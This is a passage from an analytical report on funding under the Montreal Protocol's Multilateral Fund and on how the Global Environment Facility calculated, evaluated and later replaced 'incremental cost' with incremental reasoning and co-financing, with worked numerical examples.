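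The previous budget also supported the donors' case. In 2023 TEAP estimated the need for 2024 to 2026 at about $1 billion, roughly double any earlier budget, according to IISD. The parties approved $965 million, including $429 million carried over from the previous period. Until then, the carryover had never exceeded $76 million. Australia and the United States argued that the sum approved in 2023 had far exceeded what developing countries needed.

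Unspent money can also be a sign of delay. Countries take years to draft HFC plans and get them approved, and a plan approved late usually costs as much as one approved on time. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the replenishment to match the needs TEAP had identified. Other developing countries pointed out that they would be finishing their HCFC phase-out while starting to cut HFCs, as manufacturing and transport costs rose.

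The sharpest proposal was to limit China's funding. The Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment*, in the draft of 16 July, records that Canada, on behalf of a group of developed countries outside the EU, wanted TEAP's low estimate to keep funding for the largest consumer on the earlier timetable at its level of the past five years. The draft puts that level at $27 million, or 24 per cent of all approvals. Total approvals would then be about $113 million, so the $27 million is presumably a yearly average, which comes to $81 million over three years. TEAP's low estimate included about $277 million in new HCFC funding for China over the same period.

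China opposed using a selective method for individual countries. Its objection was reasonable, since a past average is a poor guide to the cost of a final phase-out, when no cheap factories are left to choose from. But past conversions in China had cost far less per kilogram than elsewhere, so donors had reason to look at the country separately.

Several delegations resisted any estimate based on the latest consumption. The compromise, which the Ozone Secretariat posted on 17 July, used each side's method for one end of the range. TEAP was to base the low end on the most recently reported consumption, and the high end on treaty baselines for HFCs and the HCFC tonnage still eligible for funding. It was also to price the work in three ways: at historical rates, at each country's rates over the past six years, and at each country's average funding over those years.

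The revised range was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from the November negotiations. Both ends had fallen by only about 4 per cent, which is surprisingly little for a low end meant to rest on actual use. Increases elsewhere may have offset the saving, TEAP may have kept the actual-use scenario out of its headline range, or unused allowances may have made up less of the estimate than the delegates in Bangkok had supposed.

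### Countries too small for a price per kilogram

For the smallest consumers, the choice between allowed and actual use hardly matters, because their costs depend little on either tonnage. A country that must cut two tonnes would get $10,200 at $5.10 per kilogram. The cheapest technician training in the plans TEAP reviewed cost $12,000, and the country would still need import quotas, customs checks and someone to run them.

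The fund already makes an exception for these countries by paying flat sums in eight bands. The first stage of an HFC plan brings $135,000 in the lowest band and $360,000 in the highest. Cuba, Samoa, the Cook Islands and others argued in July that small consumers still face a disproportionate burden. TEAP's figures support them. The fixed costs of setting up the system take up 30 to 60 per cent of the money. Training takes another 16 to 26 per cent for small consumers and as much as 47 per cent for very small ones, which leaves little for new technology.

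Funding for these countries is also about to shrink. Until 2029 they receive both HCFC and HFC funding, which together give a country in the lowest band $325,500. If the second HFC stage pays the same as the first, that country will receive $135,000, or 59 per cent less, while its required cut rises from 10 to 30 per cent of its treaty baseline. One remedy TEAP illustrated would keep funding at the combined level and raise the lowest two bands to match the third, at $418,000.

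Most of these are incremental costs in the ordinary sense, because a country without HFC limits would not need HFC quotas. A donor could reasonably ask how much of the system the country already built for HCFCs. A customs database can probably handle another gas at little extra cost, but technicians who have never worked with flammable coolants need new training.

Cuba proposed that the Executive Committee consider TEAP's findings when it reviews its cost guidelines in 2028. The EU, Canada and the United States objected that the report was not meant for making requests to the committee. No Cuban delegate was in the room when the item came up again on the last day, and the meeting closed it. The meeting did instruct TEAP to estimate a possible increase for small consumers in the second stage, but only as a high-end scenario.

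### Why $695 million

The parties agreed on a package in Kigali early on 7 November. According to the Ozone Secretariat, it consists of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over.

| Millions of dollars | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 526 | 360 |
| Carried over | 429 | 335 |
| Interest | 11 | – |
| Total | 965 | 695 |

The total is the second-largest budget in the fund's history, but the new money is less than in any replenishment since 1994, even before adjusting for inflation. Those earlier replenishments also did not have to pay for completing the HCFC phase-out and cutting HFCs at the same time.

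Unspent funds account for part of this. The Ozone Secretariat's announcement mentions their efficient use, and donors had little reason to send more money while the fund already held $335 million. But the carry-over explains only why new contributions are lower than the total. If the parties had accepted TEAP's revised low estimate and subtracted the carry-over, donors would have owed $895 million, which is $535 million more than they agreed to.

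Some cost corrections were plausible, such as slower ratification and fewer unused tonnes, but they would have to be very large to explain the rest. TEAP's low estimate in May included $451 million for HCFCs and $129 million for running the fund and its national offices. Subtracting both from $695 million leaves $115 million for HFCs, compared with the $702 million TEAP thought necessary. Even holding China to $81 million would free only about $200 million of the HCFC money.

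Past spending comes much closer to the agreed figure. If the fund received everything it expected for 2024 to 2026 and carried over $335 million, it used about $630 million. The new budget is 10 per cent more than that. The announcement gives no calculation, so the match may be a coincidence, but it fits the donors' argument in July that the fund should plan around what it had shown it could spend.

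Donors' budget limits probably mattered too. One delegate in Bangkok had stressed national budget constraints, and allAfrica's report from Kigali described financial pressures that could complicate a large package. A government that had already decided to pay less could also use the argument about realistic need. A concern for realistic need and a wish to pay less would lead to the same sum, so no one can tell from the sum which motive prevailed.

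The budget does not change any country's legal limits. If TEAP overestimated the need, the fund can approve the plans countries submit. If TEAP was right, the committee will have to postpone some plans or agree to pay less for each. The postponed claims will fall in 2030 to 2032, when TEAP already expects a need of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion.

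## The Global Environment Facility: paying for the global share of a project

The purpose of the spending is plain when the Multilateral Fund pays a factory to stop using a gas, but GEF projects usually serve both a local and a global purpose. A hydroelectric plant built in place of a coal-fired one supplies homes with electricity and slows climate change. A protected forest keeps a town's water clean and shelters rare species. The GEF pays only for the global benefits, so its staff and the recipient have to work out how much of the project's cost to attribute to them.

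Governments discussed the principle long before the GEF existed. IUCN, an international conservation organisation, traces it to the preparations for the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm. "Additionality" then meant that money on top of existing aid should cover the incremental cost of adding environmental measures to development projects.

### The treaty wording

The climate and biodiversity conventions and the GEF Instrument, which is the fund's founding document, use similar phrases with some important differences.

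| Text | What donors pay | What it is for | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, Article 4.3, on reporting | "agreed full costs" | Reports that Article 12.1 requires | Not stated |
| Climate, Article 4.3, on action | "agreed full incremental costs" | "implementing measures" covered by Article 4.1 | The country and the entity running the financial mechanism, on the measures |
| Biodiversity, Article 20.2 | "agreed full incremental costs to them" | "measures which fulfill the obligations of this Convention" | The country and the "institutional structure", on the costs |
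| GEF Instrument | "agreed incremental costs" | "measures to achieve agreed global environmental benefits" | Not stated |

A country would not write reports for the climate convention if the convention did not exist. The baseline cost of reporting is therefore zero, so the incremental cost equals the full cost.

For climate action, the country and the GEF have to agree on the measures, while for biodiversity they have to agree on the costs. This gives a country a slightly better argument over climate money, because the GEF can less easily object to the price of a measure it has already accepted. But the argument is far from conclusive, because the climate negotiators also put "agreed" in front of "full incremental costs" without naming who has to agree.

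The Instrument also requires that the benefits be global, a condition that neither article contains. At the biodiversity talks, Norway asked about paying for biodiversity that matters mainly within one country, and Johnson, the GEF's administrator, replied that the fund had not focused on it. According to IISD, Malaysia called both "incremental costs" and "global benefits" undefinable and asked whether the GEF would stop using the terms. Johnson defended incremental cost as a necessary rule for sharing out limited money. That is a good reason to have some rule, but it doesn't answer Malaysia's objection that this one couldn't be defined.

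The biodiversity convention also called for an indicative list of incremental costs, like the Multilateral Fund's. IISD reported that a working group asked the convention's secretariat to establish what "full incremental costs" meant and then provide a list. But the GEF refused to specify eligible costs. It reasoned that only the increment in any expenditure qualifies, so a list might lead countries to expect payment for the whole amount.

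### What happened to "full"

The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which drafted the climate convention, later discussed how to apply the phrase. Its secretariat's July 1993 paper, *Approaches to the determination of agreed full incremental costs*, suggested that "full" might signal a more liberal view of which costs to cover, and that funding had to be full enough to give developing countries an incentive to carry out the convention. It also called for including indirect costs in the calculation.

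After hearing delegates' comments, the secretariat revised the note in December. The new version, also titled *Approaches to the Determination of Agreed Full Incremental Costs* (Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, 1993), omits the remark about a liberal interpretation and leaves open whether to count indirect costs. The secretariat still wanted to give countries an incentive, but it now also wanted to use the available money effectively. The following year the committee settled for a "flexible, pragmatic and case-by-case" approach and left the guidelines for later.

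In 1996, the GEF's council adopted a policy that interpreted "full" generously, although the word doesn't appear in the Instrument. According to the GEF Evaluation Office, staff were to look for every incremental cost, including opportunity costs, and not to subtract domestic benefits. But the policy also recommended relying on identifiable spending, partly because calculating opportunity costs was controversial. A recipient claiming lost income and the GEF excluding it could therefore both cite the policy, relying on different passages.

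In guidance issued between 1997 and 1999, the GEF's secretariat no longer used the word "full". The GEF Evaluation Office linked this omission to the common misunderstanding that the GEF should never pay for anything with local benefits.

### A method for every kind of project

During its pilot phase, from 1991 to 1994, the GEF approved projects without calculating their incremental cost. Ken King, a senior environmental specialist at the fund, was already working on a method for doing so. *Incremental Costs for Global Environmental Benefits* (King 1993) surveyed the conceptual and practical issues for a workshop in New Delhi. He also wrote a GEF working paper, *The incremental costs of global environmental benefits*, to explain a concept that he thought crucial and poorly understood.

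The New Delhi workshop was part of the Program for Measuring Incremental Cost for the Environment (PRINCE), which King hoped would produce one interpretation of incremental cost for climate, ozone, biodiversity and international waters. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Agreed full incremental costs* (1994) describes PRINCE's plans for studies of power, transport and forests, and for training videos and computer programs. Power companies in Latin America carried out case studies. PRINCE dealt only with measuring costs, not with deciding which ones donors should pay. The GEF closed the programme's trust funds in 2003 with $1.1 million of about $3 million unspent.

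The 1996 policy turned this work into a procedure. Project planners were to describe the baseline and the alternative, decide which effects to count, and subtract the baseline's cost from the alternative's. The GEF and the recipient would then negotiate over the result.

A baseline had to meet the country's own goals and be technically feasible, economically attractive, financially realistic and "environmentally reasonable". It was supposed to come from existing national plans, so that the country would follow it even if the GEF paid nothing. The alternative had to provide the same domestic benefits as the baseline and add a global benefit, at the lowest cost.

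### A power station, with and without the savings

Suppose a country plans a coal-fired power station that costs $90 million to build and burns $7 million of coal a year for 20 years. A hydroelectric plant would supply the same electricity without fuel, but would cost $180 million to build. Other running costs are the same. Smoke from the coal plant would cause $2 million a year in medical bills and lost work. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the present values are as follows.

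| Millions of dollars | Coal (baseline) | Hydro (alternative) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 90.0 | 180.0 | +90.0 |
| Coal, 20 years | 59.6 | 0 | −59.6 |
| Cost after fuel savings | 149.6 | 180.0 | +30.4 |
| Illness from smoke, 20 years | 17.0 | 0 | −17.0 |
| Cost after fuel savings and cleaner air | 166.6 | 180.0 | +13.4 |

The incremental cost is $90 million before savings. It falls to $30.4 million if we deduct the cost of the coal the country no longer has to buy, and to $13.4 million if we also deduct the benefit of cleaner air.

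The GEF would probably have started from $30.4 million. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat reported that the GEF was adopting the World Bank's practice for ozone projects, which subtracted direct financial savings but subtracted environmental or uncertain benefits only partly or not at all. The 1996 policy gives the same result because it counts coal as a baseline cost that the new plant avoids, and cleaner air as a domestic benefit that the country keeps.

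The line between the two kinds of saving is less firm than this suggests. Johnson told the biodiversity negotiators that the GEF would deduct domestic benefits case by case, when it could easily put a money value on them. If a health ministry had carefully estimated the cost of smoke-related illness, the GEF would have had a figure it could use to reduce that country's grant.

The discount rate matters even more. Some analysts wanted a low rate for climate projects, out of fairness to future generations. At 5 per cent instead of 10, the coal savings are worth $87.2 million and the incremental cost falls from $30.4 million to $2.8 million. The lower rate, though meant to help future generations, would have almost eliminated the grant for a plant that protects them. The committee's secretariat preferred to use the same rate as for other development projects, because the calculation does not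 include the value of the global benefit.

GEF policy requires planners to put a figure on costs, but lets them describe the domestic and global benefits without one. The GEF therefore does not have to show that the avoided carbon dioxide is worth $30.4 million.

### Where to draw the system boundary

The system boundary defines what the calculation takes into account. Under the 1996 policy, it should cover every significant difference between the baseline and the alternative, including effects on other industries.

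Suppose the dam is far from any city and needs a power line costing $20 million. Widening the boundary from the two power stations to include the line raises the incremental cost from $30.4 million to $50.4 million. The dam may also reduce the catch of fishermen downstream and attract tourists to its new lake. The recipient receives more if the boundary includes the fishermen's losses but not the income from tourism, and the donors pay less if it does the opposite. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because both effects are real and hard to forecast.

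Even the cost of the power line may not be incremental. If the national electricity plan already included a line through the same valley, the country would have built the line without the dam. The committee's secretariat therefore thought that some of the best opportunities required comparing alternative plans for a whole sector. That would catch effects that a single project leaves out, but negotiators would have to agree on how the sector would otherwise have developed.

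The 1996 policy left most of the negotiating to people close to the project. A manager from an agency such as the World Bank would prepare the estimate with the country's technical staff at an early stage. The GEF's secretariat would then review it and recommend an amount. Under the GEF's governing rules, decisions above that level needed the support of both 60 per cent of member states and donors providing 60 per cent of contributions. Aubertin, Caron and Vivien (1996), in *The GEF and the concept of incremental cost*, observe that this gave rich and poor countries, as groups, a veto each.

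### Why a forest is harder to price

The GEF requires the alternative to provide the same domestic benefits as the baseline. A hydroelectric plant can meet this requirement when it replaces a coal plant, because both produce electricity, but a protected forest does not replace the beef or timber that the land would otherwise have yielded. Taken literally, the requirement means that a conservation project must also find local people another way to earn the lost income.

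Suppose a country wants to protect 50,000 hectares that farmers would otherwise clear for cattle. Guards cost $1 million a year. The farmers would have earned $60 a hectare, or $3 million a year. The standing forest saves a nearby town $800,000 a year on water treatment.

| What the payment covers | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Guards only | 1.0 |
| Guards and lost farm income | 4.0 |
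| The same, after deducting the town's savings | 3.2 |

Müller (2000), analyzing the biodiversity convention, treats the minimum compensation as the development income a country gives up minus the damage it avoids to its own environment. On that view, a payment for guards alone is much too low. But the farm income is hard to verify, because the government knows more about the land than the GEF does. If half the land is too steep for cattle, the loss falls to $1.5 million a year.

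The benefits are also hard to separate because the same trees shelter the species and filter the water. A fund can deduct the $800,000, but the town's savings would not help the farmers, who bear most of the cost. The 1996 policy directed planners to address cases where the costs and benefits fell on different groups.

A further difficulty is that the forest needs protection for as long as the species are to survive. At 10 per cent, $4 million a year for ever has a present value of $40 million, while five years of guards cost only $3.8 million. Aubertin and colleagues noted that funding agencies could not pay running costs or compensate for lost income indefinitely. Many of the projects countries proposed therefore gave a growing role to ecotourism, which could show international interest in a site and bring in money after the grant ended. The researchers suspected that planners had given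 little thought to the damage tourists can do to fragile places.

GEF literature also avoided the word "compensation", although the word describes the payment for lost farm income quite accurately. According to Aubertin and colleagues, *Incremental Cost and Biodiversity Conservation* (Pearce and Barrett, 1993), a paper for a GEF workshop, presented incremental cost as a way to negotiate the compensation due to the host country. Aubertin and colleagues thought the fund feared that the word would encourage claims at international conferences.

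The GEF's secretariat responded to these difficulties by simplifying the calculation. Its 1997 guidance distinguished activities that replace something in the baseline from "complementary" ones that only add to it, and gave managing protected areas as an example of the second kind. Planners no longer had to estimate the cost of the baseline for complementary activities. This was sensible for an existing park that needed better equipment. But for a new park that kept farmers out, it left out the largest cost, the farmers' lost income, which planners can count only by estimating what the land would otherwise have earned.

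Supporters continued to defend the method. *Paradigm Case Illustrations of Incremental Cost Analysis* (1998) conceded that applying the method to biodiversity had always been uncertain, but used worked cases to argue that planners could apply the same logic to every GEF project. Worked cases can show planners how to reason consistently, but not what a particular group of farmers would have done without the project.

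### The penalty for good policy

A neighbouring country might have the same power station costs but a stricter law that requires $40 million of filters on every coal plant. Its baseline plant would then cost $130 million to build. Hydro would cost only $50 million more and save $59.6 million of coal, so the incremental cost would be negative. The country would receive nothing, while the country without the law could claim $30.4 million.

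Müller describes the same effect for national parks, and warns that governments might distort their policies to qualify for more money.

The argument for the rule is that paying the stricter country would add no protection if it was going to build the dam anyway, and the $30.4 million could make a difference elsewhere. This is convincing for a single unexpected project but weaker for a permanent fund, because a government that knows the rule can postpone a law until the grant arrives.

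The GEF's council hoped to avoid the penalty by judging baselines for "environmental reasonableness", which it never defined. In the example, the GEF could spend $60.8 million more or less depending on the definition, though it would treat the two countries equally either way. If it treats filters as a reasonable minimum and assumes them in both baselines, neither country receives anything. If it ignores them in both, each can claim $30.4 million, and the GEF pays the stricter country for a dam that was already the cheaper choice.

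A fund could also require a country to reform its policies before receiving money. Cervigni used his model to estimate how large an incentive a host country would need to give up a distorted baseline. He also found that, under one assumption about how the two sides value their gains, incremental cost funding did better than leaving the host country to act alone, even if the distortions remained. So a fund may have good reason to base its payment on a distorted baseline where reform is unlikely, although it will then pay more than it should.

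Even when the baseline was honest, the GEF could not easily tell good protection from bad, so Müller expected some countries to offer areas with little biodiversity or to protect them poorly. The GEF's main sanction was to move its money to another country. But donors want to protect the places with the most species, so withdrawing from a country that has them would defeat their purpose.

### Projects that look too good to fund

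If coal in the first country cost $11 million a year instead of $7 million, the hydroelectric plant would save $93.7 million in fuel. It would then cost less than the coal plant over its lifetime, so under a strict calculation it would get no grant. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat said in July 1993 that deducting local benefits could make the "best" projects ineligible.

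Donors answered that a project that pays for itself doesn't need a grant. But the hydroelectric plant costs $90 million more at the start and the savings arrive over 20 years, so a country may be unable to raise the money.

The same problem affects projects that do receive a grant. If a project saves $7 million a year on coal and receives a grant of $30.4 million, the country still has to borrow $59.6 million. At 10 per cent interest over 20 years, the repayments are $7 million a year, which the coal savings just cover. At 14 per cent they are $9 million, so the country loses $2 million a year even though the GEF has supposedly paid the full incremental cost.

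In December the secretariat suggested loans on easy terms for such projects. Loans suit them because the country lacks cash at the start and can repay from what the project saves. The secretariat also suggested widening the system boundary to include the risks of unfamiliar technology and the cost of gathering information or developing a market. A project that seemed profitable might then have a positive incremental cost. These added costs are often real, but planners who know that a project needs a positive incremental cost also have a reason to find them.

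Each side could accuse the other of free riding. If the GEF pays for cleaner local air, the recipient gets a local benefit from a fund meant for global problems. If the recipient builds the hydroelectric plant with its own development money, the rest of the world shares the climate benefit without paying for it. A strict deduction for local benefits also gives a government no financial reason to prefer a project with both local and global benefits to one with the same local benefits alone.

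The GEF was often lenient in practice. Its *Guidelines for Project Financing* (2011) acknowledged that the fund had paid more than a strict incremental analysis would allow, and so had paid for significant local benefits. The fund explained that many of the problems were new and that it wanted to encourage innovation. It also cited soil degradation and chemical pollution, where much of the benefit is local and the global share is hard to separate. After two decades of flexibility, it promised to be more rigorous.

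Strict separation can also favour poorly designed projects. Aubertin and colleagues found that incremental cost was easiest to identify when planners had designed an ordinary development project and added an environmental section later, because the added section had its own budget. Planners who combined development and conservation from the outset had the most trouble showing which part of the project was global.

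### Who can do the calculation

A finance ministry unfamiliar with system boundaries is at a disadvantage when a grant depends on one. Before the requirement ended, the GEF Evaluation Office reported that the GEF published its guidance only in English and that international consultants or agency staff almost always did the calculation. Recipient governments mainly supplied the data. This makes "agreed" a doubtful description, since a government can hardly negotiate over a figure it doesn't know how to check.

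Officials may learn the method through practice. In the Brazilian state of São Paulo, officials took an active part in deciding which costs of a forest restoration project were global and which were local. World Bank and United Nations staff said that many Brazilian officials understood the method because they had worked on earlier GEF projects. Brazil had a large GEF portfolio to learn from, but a small country that receives a grant every few years gets little practice and has less money to hire someone with more experience.

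Standard examples would have helped such countries more than training in the theory. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat proposed model projects that paired a typical baseline with a typical alternative, such as a coal plant and its replacement. A government could have started from a published case and adjusted the figures. Planners did copy earlier project documents that had won approval, but approval did not guarantee that the calculations were sound.

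### Additional cost: paying for damage instead of protection

Incremental cost works badly for adaptation, or preparing for the effects of climate change. A sea wall protects the people behind it but does not slow warming, so it has no global benefit for the GEF to pay for. In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago raised the question of incremental costs for adaptation on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, a group of countries especially exposed to rising seas.

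In 2001 the parties to the climate convention set up two funds that support adaptation, the Least Developed Countries Fund and the Special Climate Change Fund. The GEF manages both but applies a different rule to them, based on "additional cost". At a seminar for newcomers, the GEF (2011) defined this as the extra burden that climate change places on a vulnerable country as it tries to develop.

Suppose a country plans a coastal road for $10 million. Because the sea is rising, engineers recommend a higher road that costs $13 million. An adaptation fund can pay all of the $3 million additional cost, while the government and its usual lenders pay the other $10 million. Under its ordinary rule, the GEF would pay nothing toward the higher road, because only the people who use it benefit.

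Additional cost is calculated by the same subtraction as incremental cost, but the reason for paying is different. An incremental cost payment rewards a country for helping the rest of the world, while an additional cost payment helps a country cope with harm that others have largely caused. Additional cost payments are therefore closer to the compensation that the GEF's literature on biodiversity avoided mentioning.

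The baseline also changes for adaptation. The GEF describes it both as what a country would do without climate change and as business as usual, which can differ if a government has already decided to build the higher road with its own money. Compared with business as usual, the additional cost is zero, so the government suffers the same penalty as the country that required filters on coal plants. The cost is still $3 million compared with a world without climate change, because the government would have built the lower road if the sea were not rising. Using this second baseline removes the penalty for acting early, but it requires planners to imagine a climate that no longer exists.

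## Why the Global Environment Facility stopped requiring the calculation

Between 1995 and 2005 the GEF's council made 15 decisions about incremental cost, six of which repeated earlier requests for a clearer, simpler or more negotiable procedure. In 2005 the council agreed to an evaluation. The GEF Evaluation Office expected to recommend better methods, but its team soon decided that method was "irrelevant" to whether GEF money paid for something extra, because planners mostly did the calculation after they had designed the project. In late 2006 the office advised the council to drop the requirement.

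### What the evaluators found in the documents

The team checked whether the documents for 140 projects approved in 2005, 79 full-size and 61 medium-size, contained the required parts. Specialists rated a random sample of 86 projects, stratified by subject and size, on 37 criteria. The team also interviewed 55 people, visited Kenya, Malaysia, Panama and Thailand, and ran an online survey that 159 people started and 119 finished.

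The 1996 policy required every project to report on six aspects of its incremental cost.

| Required aspect | Projects that included it (%) | Rated strong or adequate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | 84 | 46 |
| Alternative | 78 | 48 |
| Development goals and baseline | 75 | 63 |
| Global environmental objective | 36 | 80 |
| System boundary | 22 | 49 |
| Process of agreement | 0 | 17 |

Sixty-four per cent of the projects reported on only three of the six. The low figure for the global objective is misleading, because planners usually stated the objective elsewhere in the document. The zero in the last row is more serious. None of the 140 documents had a section on how the fund and the recipient had agreed on the cost, and about 90 per cent of the agency staff interviewed did not know that they had to write one.

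The parts that planners did write were often weak. More than a third of the projects had a baseline that the reviewers could not justify as technically feasible. In more than a third, planners considered only one alternative, so they gave no evidence that it was the cheapest way to get the global benefit.

Many of the people involved did not understand the terms. A quarter of survey respondents said they had a poor grasp of "incremental cost", and over half did not understand "system boundary". Nearly half saw incremental cost as a way of reasoning, while just under a third saw it as a numerical calculation. Staff also had trouble translating the phrase into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Swahili. World Wildlife Fund staff in Nairobi avoided the phrase and told Swahili speakers that the GEF would "make life a bit better and make you work a bit harder".

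### The grant came first

Under the 1996 policy, the calculation should have guided the size of the grant and given the two sides something to negotiate over. The GEF Evaluation Office found little evidence of either. The GEF's secretariat and an agency such as the World Bank usually settled on a rough sum early, based on how much money was available, which country would receive it and how much other funders would contribute. Planners later wrote a calculation to fit that sum, a practice that staff called "retrofitting".

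The hydroelectric plant from the earlier example, which had an incremental cost of $30.4 million, shows how easy this is. Suppose the GEF has already offered $20 million and wants that to be 40 per cent of the incremental cost, which was roughly its average share. The planners need an incremental cost of $50 million, which they can get by assuming that the coal plant would have cost $70.4 million to build instead of $90 million. Staff at the secretariat and the agencies told the evaluators that people did tend to "construct" or "manipulate" baselines in this way.

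The recipient had little say in the total, so the remaining negotiation was over how to divide a fixed budget between activities that were "GEF-able" and those that were not.

The 40 per cent average is also hard to reconcile with the promise of "full" incremental cost in the climate and biodiversity conventions. If another donor covers the remaining 60 per cent with a grant, the country still receives its full incremental cost. If the money comes from the country's own treasury, or from a loan it must repay, the country itself pays for part of the global benefit.

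### How far the evidence goes

Even so, the evaluators called the principle of incremental funding "alive and well". They found that staff asked at the start what global benefit a project would add, and that this question shaped the choice of projects and activities. Reviewers judged that 80 per cent of the documents dealt adequately or better with the global objective, which supports that finding. But a good objective does not show that the grant is the right size. More than half of the projects gave too little evidence that GEF money added to existing funds instead of replacing them, which is what the principle was meant to guarantee.

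The GEF Evaluation Office also concluded that the hope of a quantitative method for every kind of project had been "clearly unrealistic". The method worked best for projects that replaced one technology with another, but by 2005 the GEF was increasingly paying to train officials, change markets and improve the management of farmland.

The quality ratings only partly support this explanation. Climate projects scored strong or adequate on 62 per cent of the criteria, biodiversity projects on 53 per cent and international waters projects on 40 per cent, roughly the expected order. But projects that combined several subjects scored 84 per cent, although they should have been among the hardest to analyse. The planners' skill and effort probably mattered too.

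The calculation might still suit power stations, even if no method suits every project. The evaluators cited two earlier studies in which the calculation had helped to focus projects and attract other funders when planners applied it rigorously from the start. The GEF could have kept it for projects of that kind and dropped it for the rest.

The evaluation could not test that option, because it did not compare projects that had taken the calculation seriously with similar projects that had not. The finding that the calculation added no value therefore rests on what people said and on how little the calculations added to the rest of each document. The sample covered only one year, so it could not show whether quality was rising or falling, and it left out proposals that the GEF had rejected.

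The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. Respondents chose whether to take part, and 57 per cent of those who finished worked for the agencies or belonged to the GEF's roster of scientific advisers. Only 8 per cent, or about ten people, were the national officials who deal with the GEF. More responses from these officials would have been useful, because they had the most to lose if the GEF underpaid. However, records show that the sections on agreement were missing, and much of the evidence for retrofitting came from staff who had little reason to invent it.

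### From incremental cost to incremental reasoning

In its *Management Response* (2006), the GEF Secretariat proposed that the calculation "be scrapped" and saw no benefit in writing new guidelines for it. The Secretariat also accepted the finding that planners had left out the future economic burden on the country. As a remedy, it proposed discussing with each country what the GEF could add, without trying to measure that burden.

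A new system for allocating money had also made the calculation less useful. Under the Resource Allocation Framework, the GEF set indicative limits on what countries could receive for biodiversity and climate projects over four years. It based the limits mainly on a country's potential to produce global benefits and how well it was governed. A government that proved a higher incremental cost for one project would usually have less left for its others.

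The council was more cautious than its advisers and declined to drop the calculation. According to the GEF's *Joint Summary of the Chairs* (2006), it decided in December to reform the requirements into "a simplified demonstration of the project baseline, incremental costs and co-funding". The following June it approved the secretariat's new guidelines, under which the demonstration covered the business-as-usual scenario, "incremental reasoning", the project's fit with GEF strategy, and co-funding (GEF, 2007). Incremental costs were no longer on the list, so the calculation was no longer necessary.

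The council's decision also left out a recommendation that would have helped recipients. The evaluators wanted the GEF to restore "full cost" from the 1996 policy, so that it would pay the local costs of producing a global benefit. They cited an earlier evaluation, which found that a narrower reading had led to badly designed projects, some of which achieved nothing.

Incremental reasoning is an argument, mostly in words, that GEF money will turn a project with national benefits into one with global benefits. The 2007 guidelines divide it into five steps, which the GEF IEO's *An Evaluative Approach to Assessing the GEF's Additionality* (2020) sets out. (The IEO, or Independent Evaluation Office, is the evaluation office under a later name.) For the hydroelectric plant, they would go roughly as follows:

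1. Describe the environmental problem and what would happen without the GEF. The country would build a coal plant.
2. Identify the global benefit and how it fits the GEF's strategy. The dam would avoid carbon dioxide emissions.
3. Set targets and indicators, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided by a certain year.
4. Explain what the GEF's money adds. By the time of final approval, this is a one-page account.
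5. Negotiate how much other funders will contribute.

A planner can complete all five steps without finding out what the coal plant or its fuel would cost.

### Co-financing fills the gap

With no calculation to set the grant, other funders' contributions became more important. In its 2011 guidelines on project financing, the GEF reduced the procedure to three steps and asked for quantitative estimates of the "baseline project". It defined this as the continuing and planned activities that other funders pay for and that the GEF's part depends on.

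The new baseline is closer to a list of other parties' budgets than to the original formula's prediction of what the country would do without the GEF. A park that already has guards and needs more fits the new definition well, but the coal plant does not, because the country will never build it if the GEF project goes ahead.

The order of the calculation also changed. The GEF now considers how much other funders can provide before it arrives at the "agreed incremental cost", which makes that cost close to a funding gap. Suppose the government and its lenders can raise $150 million for the $180 million dam. That leaves $30 million for the GEF to consider. If they can raise $165 million, that leaves $15 million, even though the costs of coal and hydroelectric power are the same.

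This has practical advantages. The GEF requires letters of commitment from the other funders before final approval, and a signed letter is much easier to check than a prediction. A government that puts in its own money also has a reason to keep the project going. The evaluators reported that other funders had generally delivered what they promised.

But co-financing is weak evidence of what would have happened without the GEF. If others pay most of a project's cost, they may have been willing to pay all of it. The evaluators nevertheless treated the larger share paid by other funders as a sign that GEF money was additional. Elsewhere in the same report, they conceded that a co-funder might have taken its contribution from another environmental project, and that it would be impossible to find out. The GEF IEO later acknowledged that co-financing alone does not ensure that a grant adds substantial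 value.

The rule can also disadvantage countries that struggle to attract lenders. A draft decision under the UN climate convention noted developing countries' concerns about co-financing requirements, particularly for adaptation (UNFCCC, 2006). The evaluators accepted that the GEF might sometimes have to pay the whole cost of a global benefit, for instance when other funders considered a country with unique wildlife too risky.

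### Is anyone doing the reasoning?

In December 2018 the evaluation office presented a wider test to the council, which endorsed it for use in evaluations. The test defines "additionality" as the difference the GEF made, and evaluators look for it in six areas: the environment, laws and regulations, institutions, finance, living standards and innovation. For finance, they ask whether the GEF's involvement brought in more money than would otherwise have come. The test does not cover whether the grant met the recipient's extra cost.

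The framework does recognise contributions that the old calculation missed. An annex to the GEF IEO's 2018 council paper distinguishes a grant that makes a project viable from one that enlarges it, speeds it up or adds a global component. Each kind of grant implies a different baseline. If a country would have built a dam anyway five years later, the GEF has bought five years of lower emissions and should not pay for twenty.

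To see how planners had used incremental reasoning since 2007, the office reviewed 127 projects from three funding periods.

| Funding period | Projects reviewed | Explained the GEF's role adequately (%) | Gave a measured environmental baseline anywhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 97 | 59 | 64 |
| 2010–2014 | 14 | 29 | 57 |
| 2014–2018 | 16 | 50 | 50 |

The middle column covers the section of the approval request set aside for this purpose. Across all three periods, 54 per cent of projects passed, and for another 18 per cent the section cited an explanation in a different document. The first row probably overstates the GEF's pass rate, because the office chose those projects from completed ones with at least moderately satisfactory results.

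The last row covers projects from 2014 to 2018, after the GEF had promised in 2011 to be more rigorous about baselines and increments. Half of the 16 projects still lacked an adequate explanation, and only one included a measured baseline in the reasoning itself. Sixteen projects are too few to show a decline, but they give no sign of the promised rigour. On this evidence, planners did the reasoning properly a little more than half the time.

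Results at completion look better, since final evaluations for 77 per cent of the 97 older projects gave evidence that they had achieved their intended environmental additionality. But the office called it "virtually impossible" to say what would have happened without the GEF. The 77 per cent therefore counts projects that reported the environmental results they had planned, even if those results would have happened anyway.

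### No figure to dispute

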